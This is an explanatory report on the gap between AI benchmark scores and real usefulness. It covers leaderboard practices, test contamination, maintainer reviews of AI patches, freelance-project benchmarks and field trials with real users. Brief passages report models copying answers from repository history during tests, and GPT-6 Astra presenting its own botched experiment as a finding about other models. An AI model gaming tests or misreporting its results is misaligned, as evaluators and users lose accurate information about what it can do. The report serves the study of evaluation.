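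Models can also look up the answer during the test. A project's files often come with a history of every change, which may include the human fix. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from that history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. This differs from contamination because the answer needn't have been in the training data. A careful evaluator can prevent it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch cuts off network access and deletes all history after the date of the issue. Epoch now labels that benchmark "Flawed" despite these precautions.

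Looser limits on turns and cost may also have contributed. A leaderboard on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists GPT-5 at 36.3% with up to 250 turns and no cost limit, compared with 23.3% in the original paper. That 13-point difference is almost a quarter of the 57-point rise.

Faulty tasks can't explain most of the improvement. Even if the best model, which scored 80.3%, passed all of the 34.1% of tasks that the engineers called broken, it must also have passed sound tasks worth at least 46 points. GPT-5 originally scored 23.3 points across all tasks, so performance on sound tasks at least doubled. Memory and looser limits could also have raised scores on sound tasks, but the models probably did become much better at tasks of this kind. The audit does undermine the use of 80.3% as a measure of how many such tasks a model can do.

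### Chatbot Arena and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Memorizing a fixed set of answers doesn't help much on Chatbot Arena, because the visitors write the questions. A visitor types one in, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that

P(model i beats model j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

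The site rates models on a scale like the one used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them, and a model rated 17 points above wins about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million contests on Chatbot Arena involving 243 models. Several of its authors work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed Cohere's model less often than they expected. They found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The study found no academic laboratory doing the same.

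Publishing only the best of several results tends to overstate a model's ability, because the highest score is partly luck. This is called the winner's curse. To see how noisy the scores were, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

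LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the site never had evidence that one was better. That is true, but it is compatible with the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher-ranked copy still gains four places without improving its model.

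Singh and colleagues and LMArena also disagree about how much private testing raises scores. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing but report the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in a summary and about 50 points from twenty in the main text. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a note setting out LMArena's objections, argues that the simulation mixes up luck with real differences in quality between a company's versions. On this view, benchmarks are meant to identify the better version, so only the luck is a distortion, and it shrinks as votes accumulate. In LMArena's own simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

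A rough calculation supports the lower figure. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a model's score is about 6 points on the Arena's scale. The luckiest of 27 equally good versions would typically score about two standard errors above their average, or about 13 points. That is far less than 100, but in the experiment with identical copies, 17 points were enough to pass four models.

LMArena's distinction also leaves out what visitors reward. A company that tests 27 versions learns which one Arena visitors like best, which is a proxy for what other customers need. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use, so its score may not apply to the model they deploy.

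### Who gets the questions

Each Arena contest also gives a company a real user's question, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models had a 40.9% share. Most of the gap comes from LMArena also counting "open-weight" models such as Llama, which anyone can download although their makers don't release everything used to build them. Singh and colleagues estimate that open-weight models received 29.7%, which brings their total for open models to 38.6%.

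To find out whether the data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the Arena, with another language model judging the answers. They also tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
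|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on ArenaHard but did not improve its exam score. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so the result is not direct evidence about scores on the site. ArenaHard's rankings do closely match the Arena's. However, the exam is a poor check on whether the gain was useful, because practice at answering users' questions could make a model more helpful without teaching it more chemistry or law. A test of open-ended questions from people who don't use the Arena would have been a better check.

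In the data that Cohere received, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a company with a large sample of one month's questions has seen part of the next month's test.

The audit also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only if conditions stay the same, but between 2023 and early 2025 the share of questions in English fell from over 80% to nearly 50%. A model that the site stopped showing early keeps a score based mostly on English questions, even if it would do much better or worse on the newer mix of languages.

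LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly and to state that every developer may test several versions. If a developer tests more than ten at once, the site will call the published score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes. New votes will reduce the effect of luck on the winning score, but readers still won't know how the other versions did. That is why Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every result and limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time.

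### Fresh tasks

One way to deal with contamination is to use each test only once. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers rely on contests with new tasks, in which all teams compete during the same period. They argue that evaluators should treat a test as leaked once anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. They report that every major language model they had tried could describe the contents of standard Kaggle test sets in detail. Nearly all the authors work for Kaggle, so they have long experience of dealing with cheating but also an interest in the conclusion.

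They accept the drawbacks of their rule. If a test is valid for only one round, nobody can repeat the experiment on the same questions, and a model released next year can't take this year's test on equal terms. To compare it with older models, organisers would have to run the older models on the new tasks, but companies often withdraw them.

New tasks can still contain clues to their answers. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle contest on detecting artificial "alien" signals hidden in radio telescope recordings. The organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so contestants could read the answers off the files' timestamps. The fake signals were also detectable because the code that created them stored numbers less precisely than the code for the background. In a contest on predicting earthquakes, some teams found a published paper that described the test data. Kaggle's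 many contestants look for such flaws, which helps to expose them, but often only after someone has gained from them.

### Private test sets

A secret test can be used for more than one contest, and developers can't train on its questions. But outsiders can't check the questions either. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set because anyone can download them. The 858 secret tasks came from similar projects and may well have similar faults, but only Scale can look for them. Scale Labs also says it won't put results for the secret tasks on its public leaderboards, so outsiders can't use those results to see whether developers have overfitted to the public tasks.

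Private code is expensive to obtain, so private tests tend to be small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of only ten tasks, built from code licensed from real businesses. The best model scored 38.8%. Specific Labs ran each system eight times on every task, which averages out variation in a model's answers but doesn't make ten tasks representative of all business software. If the model either always or never solved a given task, the margin of error on its score would be about ±30 points.

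Hidden test sets also become less secret with use, because every leaderboard entry reveals something about them, as Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022) note in *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks*. To test a language model hosted by its developer, the evaluator must send the questions to the developer's computers and trust the developer not to keep them.

Benchmark results are hardest to trust when the developer owns the test. Ganhotra cites the launch of GPT-5.5, when OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark, against 68.5% for the previous model. OpenAI didn't say what the tasks were, how it had checked them or how rival models scored, so buyers can't tell how good the test is.

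### Published audit trails

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. For each benchmark, it would record who reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what checks they made for leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than others, developers would also report a score on the cleaner ones. The same rules would apply to companies' internal benchmarks.

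Some developers already disclose possible memorization in footnotes. OpenAI attached a note about evidence of memorization to GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench Pro, and Anthropic disclosed that its memorization screens had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Readers of these footnotes have reason to doubt the scores but can't correct them. If developers also listed the affected tasks, anyone could exclude them and recalculate the scores.

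OpenAI has not published a list of the tasks it judged broken, and this already causes confusion. Morph's *SWE-Bench Pro*, a page by a company that sells programming tools, reports that Scale released a second version with 642 validated public tasks on 22 September 2026. That is 89 fewer than before, although OpenAI's reviews had found 200 and 249 broken tasks. Scale may have repaired the others, or it may disagree that they were broken. With OpenAI's list, outsiders could compare its findings with the new version.

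Cleaning a benchmark can introduce new bias. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, and an auditor who looks only at hard tasks removes 82, of which the model had passed 30. Its score rises from 80% to 370 out of 418, or 88.5%. Even if all the removals are justified, the new score is biased because the auditor didn't look for faults that helped the model. A fair audit needs to include a random sample of the tasks that models pass.

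Good audits are also slow and expensive. The February audit took at least 828 separate reviews by engineers and the July one 1,430, and careful reviewers still disagreed about dozens of tasks. AI agents now make the work cheaper, but in OpenAI's July audit, the agents labelled tasks as broken mainly by lenient tests in fewer than half as many cases as the engineers did. Publishing the labels also shows developers which tasks have weak tests, and they could exploit those tests for as long as the benchmark stays in use.

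An audit of this kind also does not test whether the benchmark's definition of success is adequate. It can establish that a patch passed fair tests without the model relying on a memorized solution, but software maintainers require more than that. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass.

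## Experts judging work that passed the automatic test

A fix reaches a project's users only after a maintainer merges it, or accepts it into the official code. Maintainers have to work with that code for years, so they want a fix that other people can read and that suits the rest of the program, whereas SWE-bench only runs tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much this difference matters in its March 2026 study.

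### METR's maintainer study

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one maintains Sphinx, which builds documentation, and one maintains pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had merged long before. They knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being acceptable.

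Of the AI patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests and 31 had failed. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and used the 31 to check this. They covered 27 issues, and the tests had failed a patch that a maintainer would accept on only one. With so few issues, the true share of such cases could be as high as 19%, so the check doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that many of the benchmark's tests are too strict.

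The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had merged every one. Reviewers differ in taste, and a project's standards change. A model that wrote patches exactly as good as the human ones would therefore also score about 68%, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by that figure:

adjusted rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

A model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time has an adjusted acceptance rate of 50%. The test scores don't need this adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

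On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 points higher (standard error 2.7) than their acceptance rates, adjusted for maintainers' own inconsistency. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. So even with the adjustment, maintainers would reject about 42% of the patches that pass, a share METR calls "roughly half".

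The published margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. With 47 human patches, the margin of error on that figure is about ±13 points. That alone means the gap could be anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. Some maintainers may also have recognised human patches they had seen before. If they accepted those more readily, the baseline is too high and the gap is overstated.

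When METR instead counted any patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptable, about 85% of the human patches qualified, but the models' adjusted scores were still roughly half their test scores. Maintainers' fussiness over final details therefore doesn't explain the result. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

### Why maintainers rejected patches

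Maintainers chose between three reasons for rejecting a patch. Some patches didn't properly fix the reported fault, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were badly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

These reasons correspond to different failures of the benchmark. If a patch passes the tests without fixing the fault, as with the NodeBB task in SWE-bench Pro, the tests were too lenient and the score is wrong. Better tests would catch such patches, but might never catch working patches that are badly written. For those, the score may be an accurate measure of passing tests, which is only a proxy for code that maintainers want to keep.

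The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its test-passing patches didn't fix the fault. Claude Opus 4 got few additional patches accepted. Its progress was mostly in patches that would previously have failed the tests and now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. The test score and the number of usable patches can therefore each rise with almost no change in the other.

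METR also expressed the gap as the length of task, in human working time, that a model has an even chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it estimated about 50 minutes when the work was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. These estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length.

### Whether the gap is growing

The models' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores. This is weak evidence of a real trend because the standard error is 5.5 points, which gives a margin of error of about ±11 points, and the range includes zero. The estimate also depends on only five models. Leaving out GPT-5, which did not lead this benchmark when it was released, cuts the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap between the two measures appeared to shrink.

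Even if the increase in the gap is real, the tests may not have become a worse guide. The oldest model passed the tests on about 32% of the tasks and the newest on about 66%. If maintainers had rejected 42% of each model's passing patches, the gap would have grown from 13 points to 28 just because more patches passed.

### What METR does not claim

Each model had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't present the study as a fair contest between people and AI, nor does it claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Better prompting could probably fix many of the quality problems, since nobody had told the models what each project's maintainers expect.

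The reviews also differed from normal ones. Projects usually run automatic checks on every proposed change, a practice called continuous integration, but these checks wouldn't work on old versions of the code. Maintainers had to rely on reading the patch and being told it had passed a set of tests. Two other choices favoured the models. Maintainers ignored the absence of tests that a project would normally require, and METR deleted debugging files the models had left behind.

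The study covers one benchmark and one scaffold, and the human patches in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average. Larger changes give a reviewer more to object to. Maintainers may also become stricter or more lenient as AI writes more of the code they see. The biggest limitation for a reader in December 2026 is that the newest model tested dates from September 2025. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so subtracting the study's 24-point gap from a current model's score would be wrong. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, but warns against taking a score of 60% to mean that a model can resolve 60% of real issues.

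### Epoch's own work as the test

Epoch AI tested much newer models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. For each task, a rubric lists what Epoch would require of an employee, and a model's score is the share of those requirements that its work meets. Epoch would hand over a task only to a model that scored 100% on it.

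In October 2026 the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, Hong reported 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor, but their work was still below the employee standard.

Hong and colleagues explain why meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean that 65% of the job is done. The requirements that models meet may be the easy ones, and someone still has to find and repair the rest. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The work met most of the rubric, but a reader who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion.

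Partial scores are also a poor guide to how soon a model will complete whole tasks. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% it would meet all ten about once in 75 attempts, at 82% about once in seven, and at 95% about three times in five. Real errors aren't independent, but the example shows how steady improvement on individual requirements can produce a sudden rise in completed tasks.

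Epoch's result also depends on which tasks it kept. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If evaluators remove tasks once models can do them, "no model met the standard on any task" will remain true for longer than if they had kept those tasks. The chart task is one of the clearest cases here of a capability leading to a deployed change, although Epoch doesn't report how much time it saves.

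### The Remote Labor Index

Eleven tasks from one research group can't represent office work in general. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs, games and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Ten are public, and the researchers keep the rest private so that they don't end up in models' training data.

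An AI agent gets the client's brief and input files and must produce the finished work. Three human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is acceptable and at least as good as the professional's.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but found them inadequate, especially for design, because work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. An overall judgment avoids that problem but relies more on the evaluator. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the agents' work improves and the decisions become harder.

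In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Non-experts could have spotted many of the failures. About 18% of the agents' submissions contained corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple data visualisation.

| Result published | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
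|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which also reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about ±6 points, so chance can't explain the rise or the lead.

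Better models were only part of the cause of the rise. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the evaluators gave the mid-2026 agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it was good enough or the budget of $50 per project ($150 for Claude Fable 5) ran out. The update gives no scores for the 2025 agents under these conditions, so readers can't separate the effect of the models from that of the set-up. The distinction matters less to a client, who can buy the improved set-up along with the model.

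The index's pass mark may also make progress look more abrupt than it was. When the researchers compared agents' submissions with one another in 2025, newer models generally did better, even though almost none of their work was acceptable. Much of the later jump may consist of projects that had been getting closer to the pass mark for some time. The jump is still a large practical change, because a client can do little with a floor plan that is only nearly right.

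### Expert scores that disagree

A benchmark can be a poor guide to real work even when human experts judge the results. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from many occupations, although AI's measured economic effects remained small. The same model completed 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, which also uses expert judges. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the difference to GDPval's focus on activities that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, whereas their index requires complete projects that often involve video, drawings or 3D models.

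The index also excludes projects that involve talking to a client or working in a team, and projects that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, including much programming. An agent that completed all 240 projects could still be a poor project manager or tutor.

Expert judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The researchers tuned it until it matched human verdicts on four older agents, then tried it on two newer models:

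| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older agents, used for tuning | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge put the models in nearly the right order but greatly overrated the newer ones. One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how this can happen. A client had asked for plans and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a picture that looked good but came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was crude and misshapen. To notice the problem, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which current agents often do badly. Hong found a related weakness on Epoch's tasks, where models preferred their own output to better human work. So tuning an automatic judge on last year's models doesn't make it safe to use on this year's.

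### Costs and use after acceptance

A reviewer's verdict on a finished piece of work doesn't account for what it cost to produce. Mazeika and colleagues do estimate savings, counting each project at the human price or the price of a successful AI attempt, whichever is lower, but they leave out the cost of failed attempts. Suppose a client has ten projects that would each cost $200 from a freelancer, and an agent charges $50 per attempt and succeeds on one. By this measure the client saves $150, or 7.5%. But a client who can't tell in advance which project will succeed pays $500 for ten attempts and $1,800 for freelancers to do the other nine projects, which is 15% more than hiring freelancers for all ten. With four successes the client would save 15%, before paying anyone to check the work.

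Checking an agent's work is also harder for a client than for an evaluator. The index's evaluators took about 11 minutes per project and could compare the agent's version with a professional's finished one, which a client wouldn't have.

Acceptance can also overstate or understate how useful a piece of work is. A maintainer may merge a patch that causes trouble a year later, and a floor plan may look right until a builder uses it. A rejected patch may still save a programmer an hour if it needs only a few changes. METR suggests measuring how long it takes to reach a finished patch with and without AI, including every round of review and correction. That requires watching people work, as METR did in an early-2025 trial in which experienced developers were slower when they used AI.

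## Trials and field studies with real users

Online companies can test a new model on real users more cheaply than almost anyone else, because they can run A/B tests on their own websites. A few have compared the results with the offline scores that led them to run the tests. These comparisons are the most direct evidence on whether a higher score leads to a better outcome.

### Netflix: from stored data to members

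By 2015, Netflix had largely moved on from predicting ratings, the task of the Netflix Prize, to predicting what members would watch. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe how a new ranking algorithm reached members. Engineers might start with 100 variants that differed only in their settings. They trained each variant on data that ended two days earlier, had it rank the catalogue for a sample of members, and checked where it had placed the videos those members played during those two days. One measure was mean reciprocal rank. A variant that ranked the played video fourth scored 1/4 for that member, and its overall score was the average across all members.

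Netflix used offline evaluation to choose variants, typically five to ten, for an A/B test against the current algorithm. Each member saw the same variant for the whole test, which usually lasted two to six months. If members watched more and cancelled less with a new variant, Netflix switched to it.

Stored data favour the algorithm that produced them. Suppose the current algorithm puts a crime drama at the top of 100 members' screens, and 30 of them play it. A new algorithm would have shown them a documentary instead, and 40 would have played it. The stored data contain 30 plays of the drama and perhaps two of the documentary, by members who happened to search for it. Judged on those data, the better algorithm looks much worse. The score doesn't reflect true performance, and the error grows as the new recommendations differ more from the old ones.

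Statisticians can partly correct for this if the old system made some of its choices at random. If it showed the documentary to one member in twenty, each play counts twenty times. The corrected score is noisy because it is based on few plays, and the method doesn't work for videos the old system never showed. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt rely heavily on offline experiments for lack of a better option, but don't find them "as highly predictive of A/B test outcomes as we would like".

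Human judgement was no substitute for an A/B test when Netflix compared two lists of similar titles for viewers of the political drama *House of Cards*. People tended to prefer the list that looked more relevant, which included the original British series, but the list that leaned more towards popular titles did better in the test.

Netflix's income came from monthly fees, so it wanted members to keep subscribing. Many variants improved only a narrower metric. For example, members might play more videos from a redesigned row but correspondingly fewer from the rest of the page, leaving total viewing unchanged. Such a variant passes an A/B test of plays from that row but fails at the third step, where the metric has to track the outcome Netflix wanted.

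Changes in subscriptions are also hard to detect. To measure a difference d between two groups in which a share p of members stay, each group needs about

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 / d)²

members. With half the members staying and a difference of 0.1 percentage points, n is 1.9 million, which matches Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's figure of roughly 2 million per group. If 95% stayed, about 365,000 would be enough. Even at these sizes, a true gain of exactly 0.1 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time, because chance pushes the measured gain below the line as often as above it.

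Testing several variants at once brings back the winner's curse. If ten variants change nothing, there is still roughly a one in five chance that at least one will show a statistically significant gain. Netflix learned to distrust a rise in retention that came without a rise in viewing, and when it repeated such tests, the gain usually disappeared. It also preferred to test on new members, since existing members may react to the change itself. A list of titles can attract them for a few weeks just because it is unfamiliar.

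### Booking.com's 23 comparisons

In 2019 Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez, employees of the travel website Booking.com, published a direct comparison of offline gains with business gains. They compared 23 pairs of models, each made up of a model that had already proved valuable in a randomised trial and a newer version meant to replace it. They measured the offline gain as the relative improvement in AUC or mean reciprocal rank, depending on the type of model. They measured the business gain in a new randomised trial, as the relative change in a measure such as the conversion rate, the share of visitors who book.

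Bernardi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.1 between offline gains and business gains, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.27. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect positive one. Twenty-three pairs are too few to rule out a weak positive relationship, but even a correlation of 0.27, the top of that interval, would mean offline gains accounted for only about 7% of the variation in business gains (0.27² ≈ 0.07).

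Booking.com's machine learning projects still tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects, according to The Morning Paper's *150 successful machine learning models*. The 23 comparisons only measure what happened when the company improved a model that already worked. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but it is a poor guide to who plays best among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Offline scores may likewise be better at distinguishing a good model from a useless one than at distinguishing between two good ones.

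Bernardi and colleagues suggest several explanations for the lack of correlation. One is saturation, where a model has already captured nearly all the value available from its task. If visitors can already find a suitable hotel easily, a more accurate ranking won't persuade many more of them to travel.

A second kind of saturation can make a real gain too small for the test to detect. Motohashi (2019) gives an example in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of slides explaining the Booking.com study in Japanese. The current model is right 80% of the time. The new one corrects half of its errors but makes new errors in 5% of cases, so its accuracy is 85%. The models differ for only 15% of visitors, and including the other 85% in the test dilutes any effect. Booking.com therefore compares only the visitors for whom the models disagree, which in this example cuts the traffic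 needed by a factor of nearly seven (1/0.15).

The third explanation is that the training metric is a poor proxy for the business goal. Engineers often train a model to predict clicks, which are plentiful, and hope that more bookings will follow. Data Science Central's *Surprise* quotes Bernardi and colleagues on a model that learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was viewing. Visitors clicked on them, presumably to compare them, so the model improved on its metric. But they faced so many near-identical choices that fewer of them booked.

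Accurate predictions can also unsettle people. PhocusWire reports Booking.com executive Josh Wood's account of an experiment that predicted which hotel room a business traveller would pick. The prediction was right 75% of the time, but users hated it. The metric was accurate, and the gain was lost at the fifth step, when people had to use the system.

*Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018) reports that improvements to the home-rental company's older ranking model eventually stopped increasing bookings, and that experiments then had no effect for long periods. Airbnb's engineers hoped that neural networks would help, but the first one they launched did not change bookings either, according to The Morning Paper's *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (2019). Bookings rose after they trained the network to rank the listing a guest booked above the ones the guest had passed over.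 In another test, a network trained partly to predict long visits to a listing's page increased those visits considerably but left bookings unchanged.

### Purchases at Amazon

*Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, calls the weak or missing correlation between offline and online results a major open question. The best evidence that offline metrics can predict online results comes from Amazon's product search. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models on billions of searches. They used interleaving, which merges two models' rankings into one list and records which model's products people buy. In 101 pairs, one model's rankings led to significantly more sales. The best offline metrics scored that model higher in 97% of those pairs, and they matched the interleaving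 result in 94% of all 114.

Wang and colleagues checked only whether the offline metric picked the right winner. This is an easier test than Booking.com's, because a correlation also depends on the size of the gain. A metric could pick every winner and still be useless for predicting how large the gains would be.

Their offline metrics were also unusually close to the online outcome. The stored data recorded which products people had bought, the online measure was the number of products bought, and the researchers replayed each search soon after the customer made it. When they replaced recorded purchases with an estimated probability of purchase, a seemingly small change, agreement on the 101 pairs fell to between 66% and 78%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Offline evaluation can therefore predict an online result well when the metric measures almost the same thing as the outcome,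 which a metric based on film ratings or clicks could not do.

A/B tests can still mislead if the metric is poorly chosen. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), a survey of field tests, describes a case from Microsoft's Bing search engine. During a test, a bug made the search results much worse, and queries per user went up because people had to search again to find what they wanted. Microsoft's long-term aim was a larger share of all searches, and queries per user is closely related to that share, so the broken version looked like a success.

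The same survey describes a news website where a more sophisticated recommendation algorithm raised the click rate by 35%. Changing the size and position of the recommendation box raised it by 100%, but leaderboards for recommendation algorithms don't measure the effect of such layout changes.

### A chatbot's knowledge and its users' answers

The online companies measured purchases and subscriptions. In medicine, the outcome can be whether someone with a dangerous headache goes to hospital.

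Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Nature Medicine*, tested whether chatbots help people make medical decisions. Doctors wrote the trial's ten scenarios, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients seeking* (2026). One described a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, and another described a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of three language models or to a control group that could use any source they liked. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

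Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that models given medical scenarios directly identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time and recommended the right action about 56% of the time. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in under 35% of cases and chose the right action in about 44%. They did no better than the control group, most of whom used an ordinary web search.

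In the transcripts, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition at some point in about two thirds of the conversations. Part of the drop from 95% therefore came from what users told it, as many left out symptoms that were in the scenario. The rest came after the chatbot replied. It often suggested several conditions, and the number of users who named a relevant one was only about half the number who had been offered one. The models had enough medical knowledge to pass the test, but the gain was lost at the fifth step, when people used them.

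Testing the models on simulated patients would not have revealed this. When Bean and colleagues had another language model play the patient, it did better than the human participants, and its results predicted theirs poorly. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, argues in a statement from the University of Oxford (2026) that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, as new medicines do.

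The participants acted out a written scenario, and someone with real chest pain may describe it more fully or less calmly. The models were also old by the time the results appeared. 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026) lists them as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. A newer chatbot that asks about missing symptoms before it answers might do much better, but a higher score on medical exams would not be evidence that it does.

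### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't treated in time. Google built a program that detects this damage in photographs of the eye. In laboratory tests, it matched specialists, with more than 90% accuracy. Thailand has few eye specialists, and patients at some clinics waited up to ten weeks for one to review their photographs, while the program could give a result in minutes.

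Beede and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, watched nurses in 11 Thai clinics use a program that screens eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy. The program was designed to reject photographs too poor for a reliable judgement, and in the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, and nurses were photographing long queues of patients. Some rejected images were clear enough for a nurse to be confident that the eye was healthy, but the study's rules still required a referral. For some patients, that meant losing a day's work to travel to a hospital.

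The program ran on remote servers, so clinics had to upload each photograph over the internet. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200. Some nurses also advised patients not to take part, because they expected the trip to hospital to be a hardship.

The Epic sepsis model had lost accuracy at a new hospital. Google's program lost much of its usefulness in a different way. Part of the loss came at the second step, because distribution shift made many photographs unusable. The rest came at the fifth step, because a fast answer was less useful to a patient who then had to travel for a second examination.

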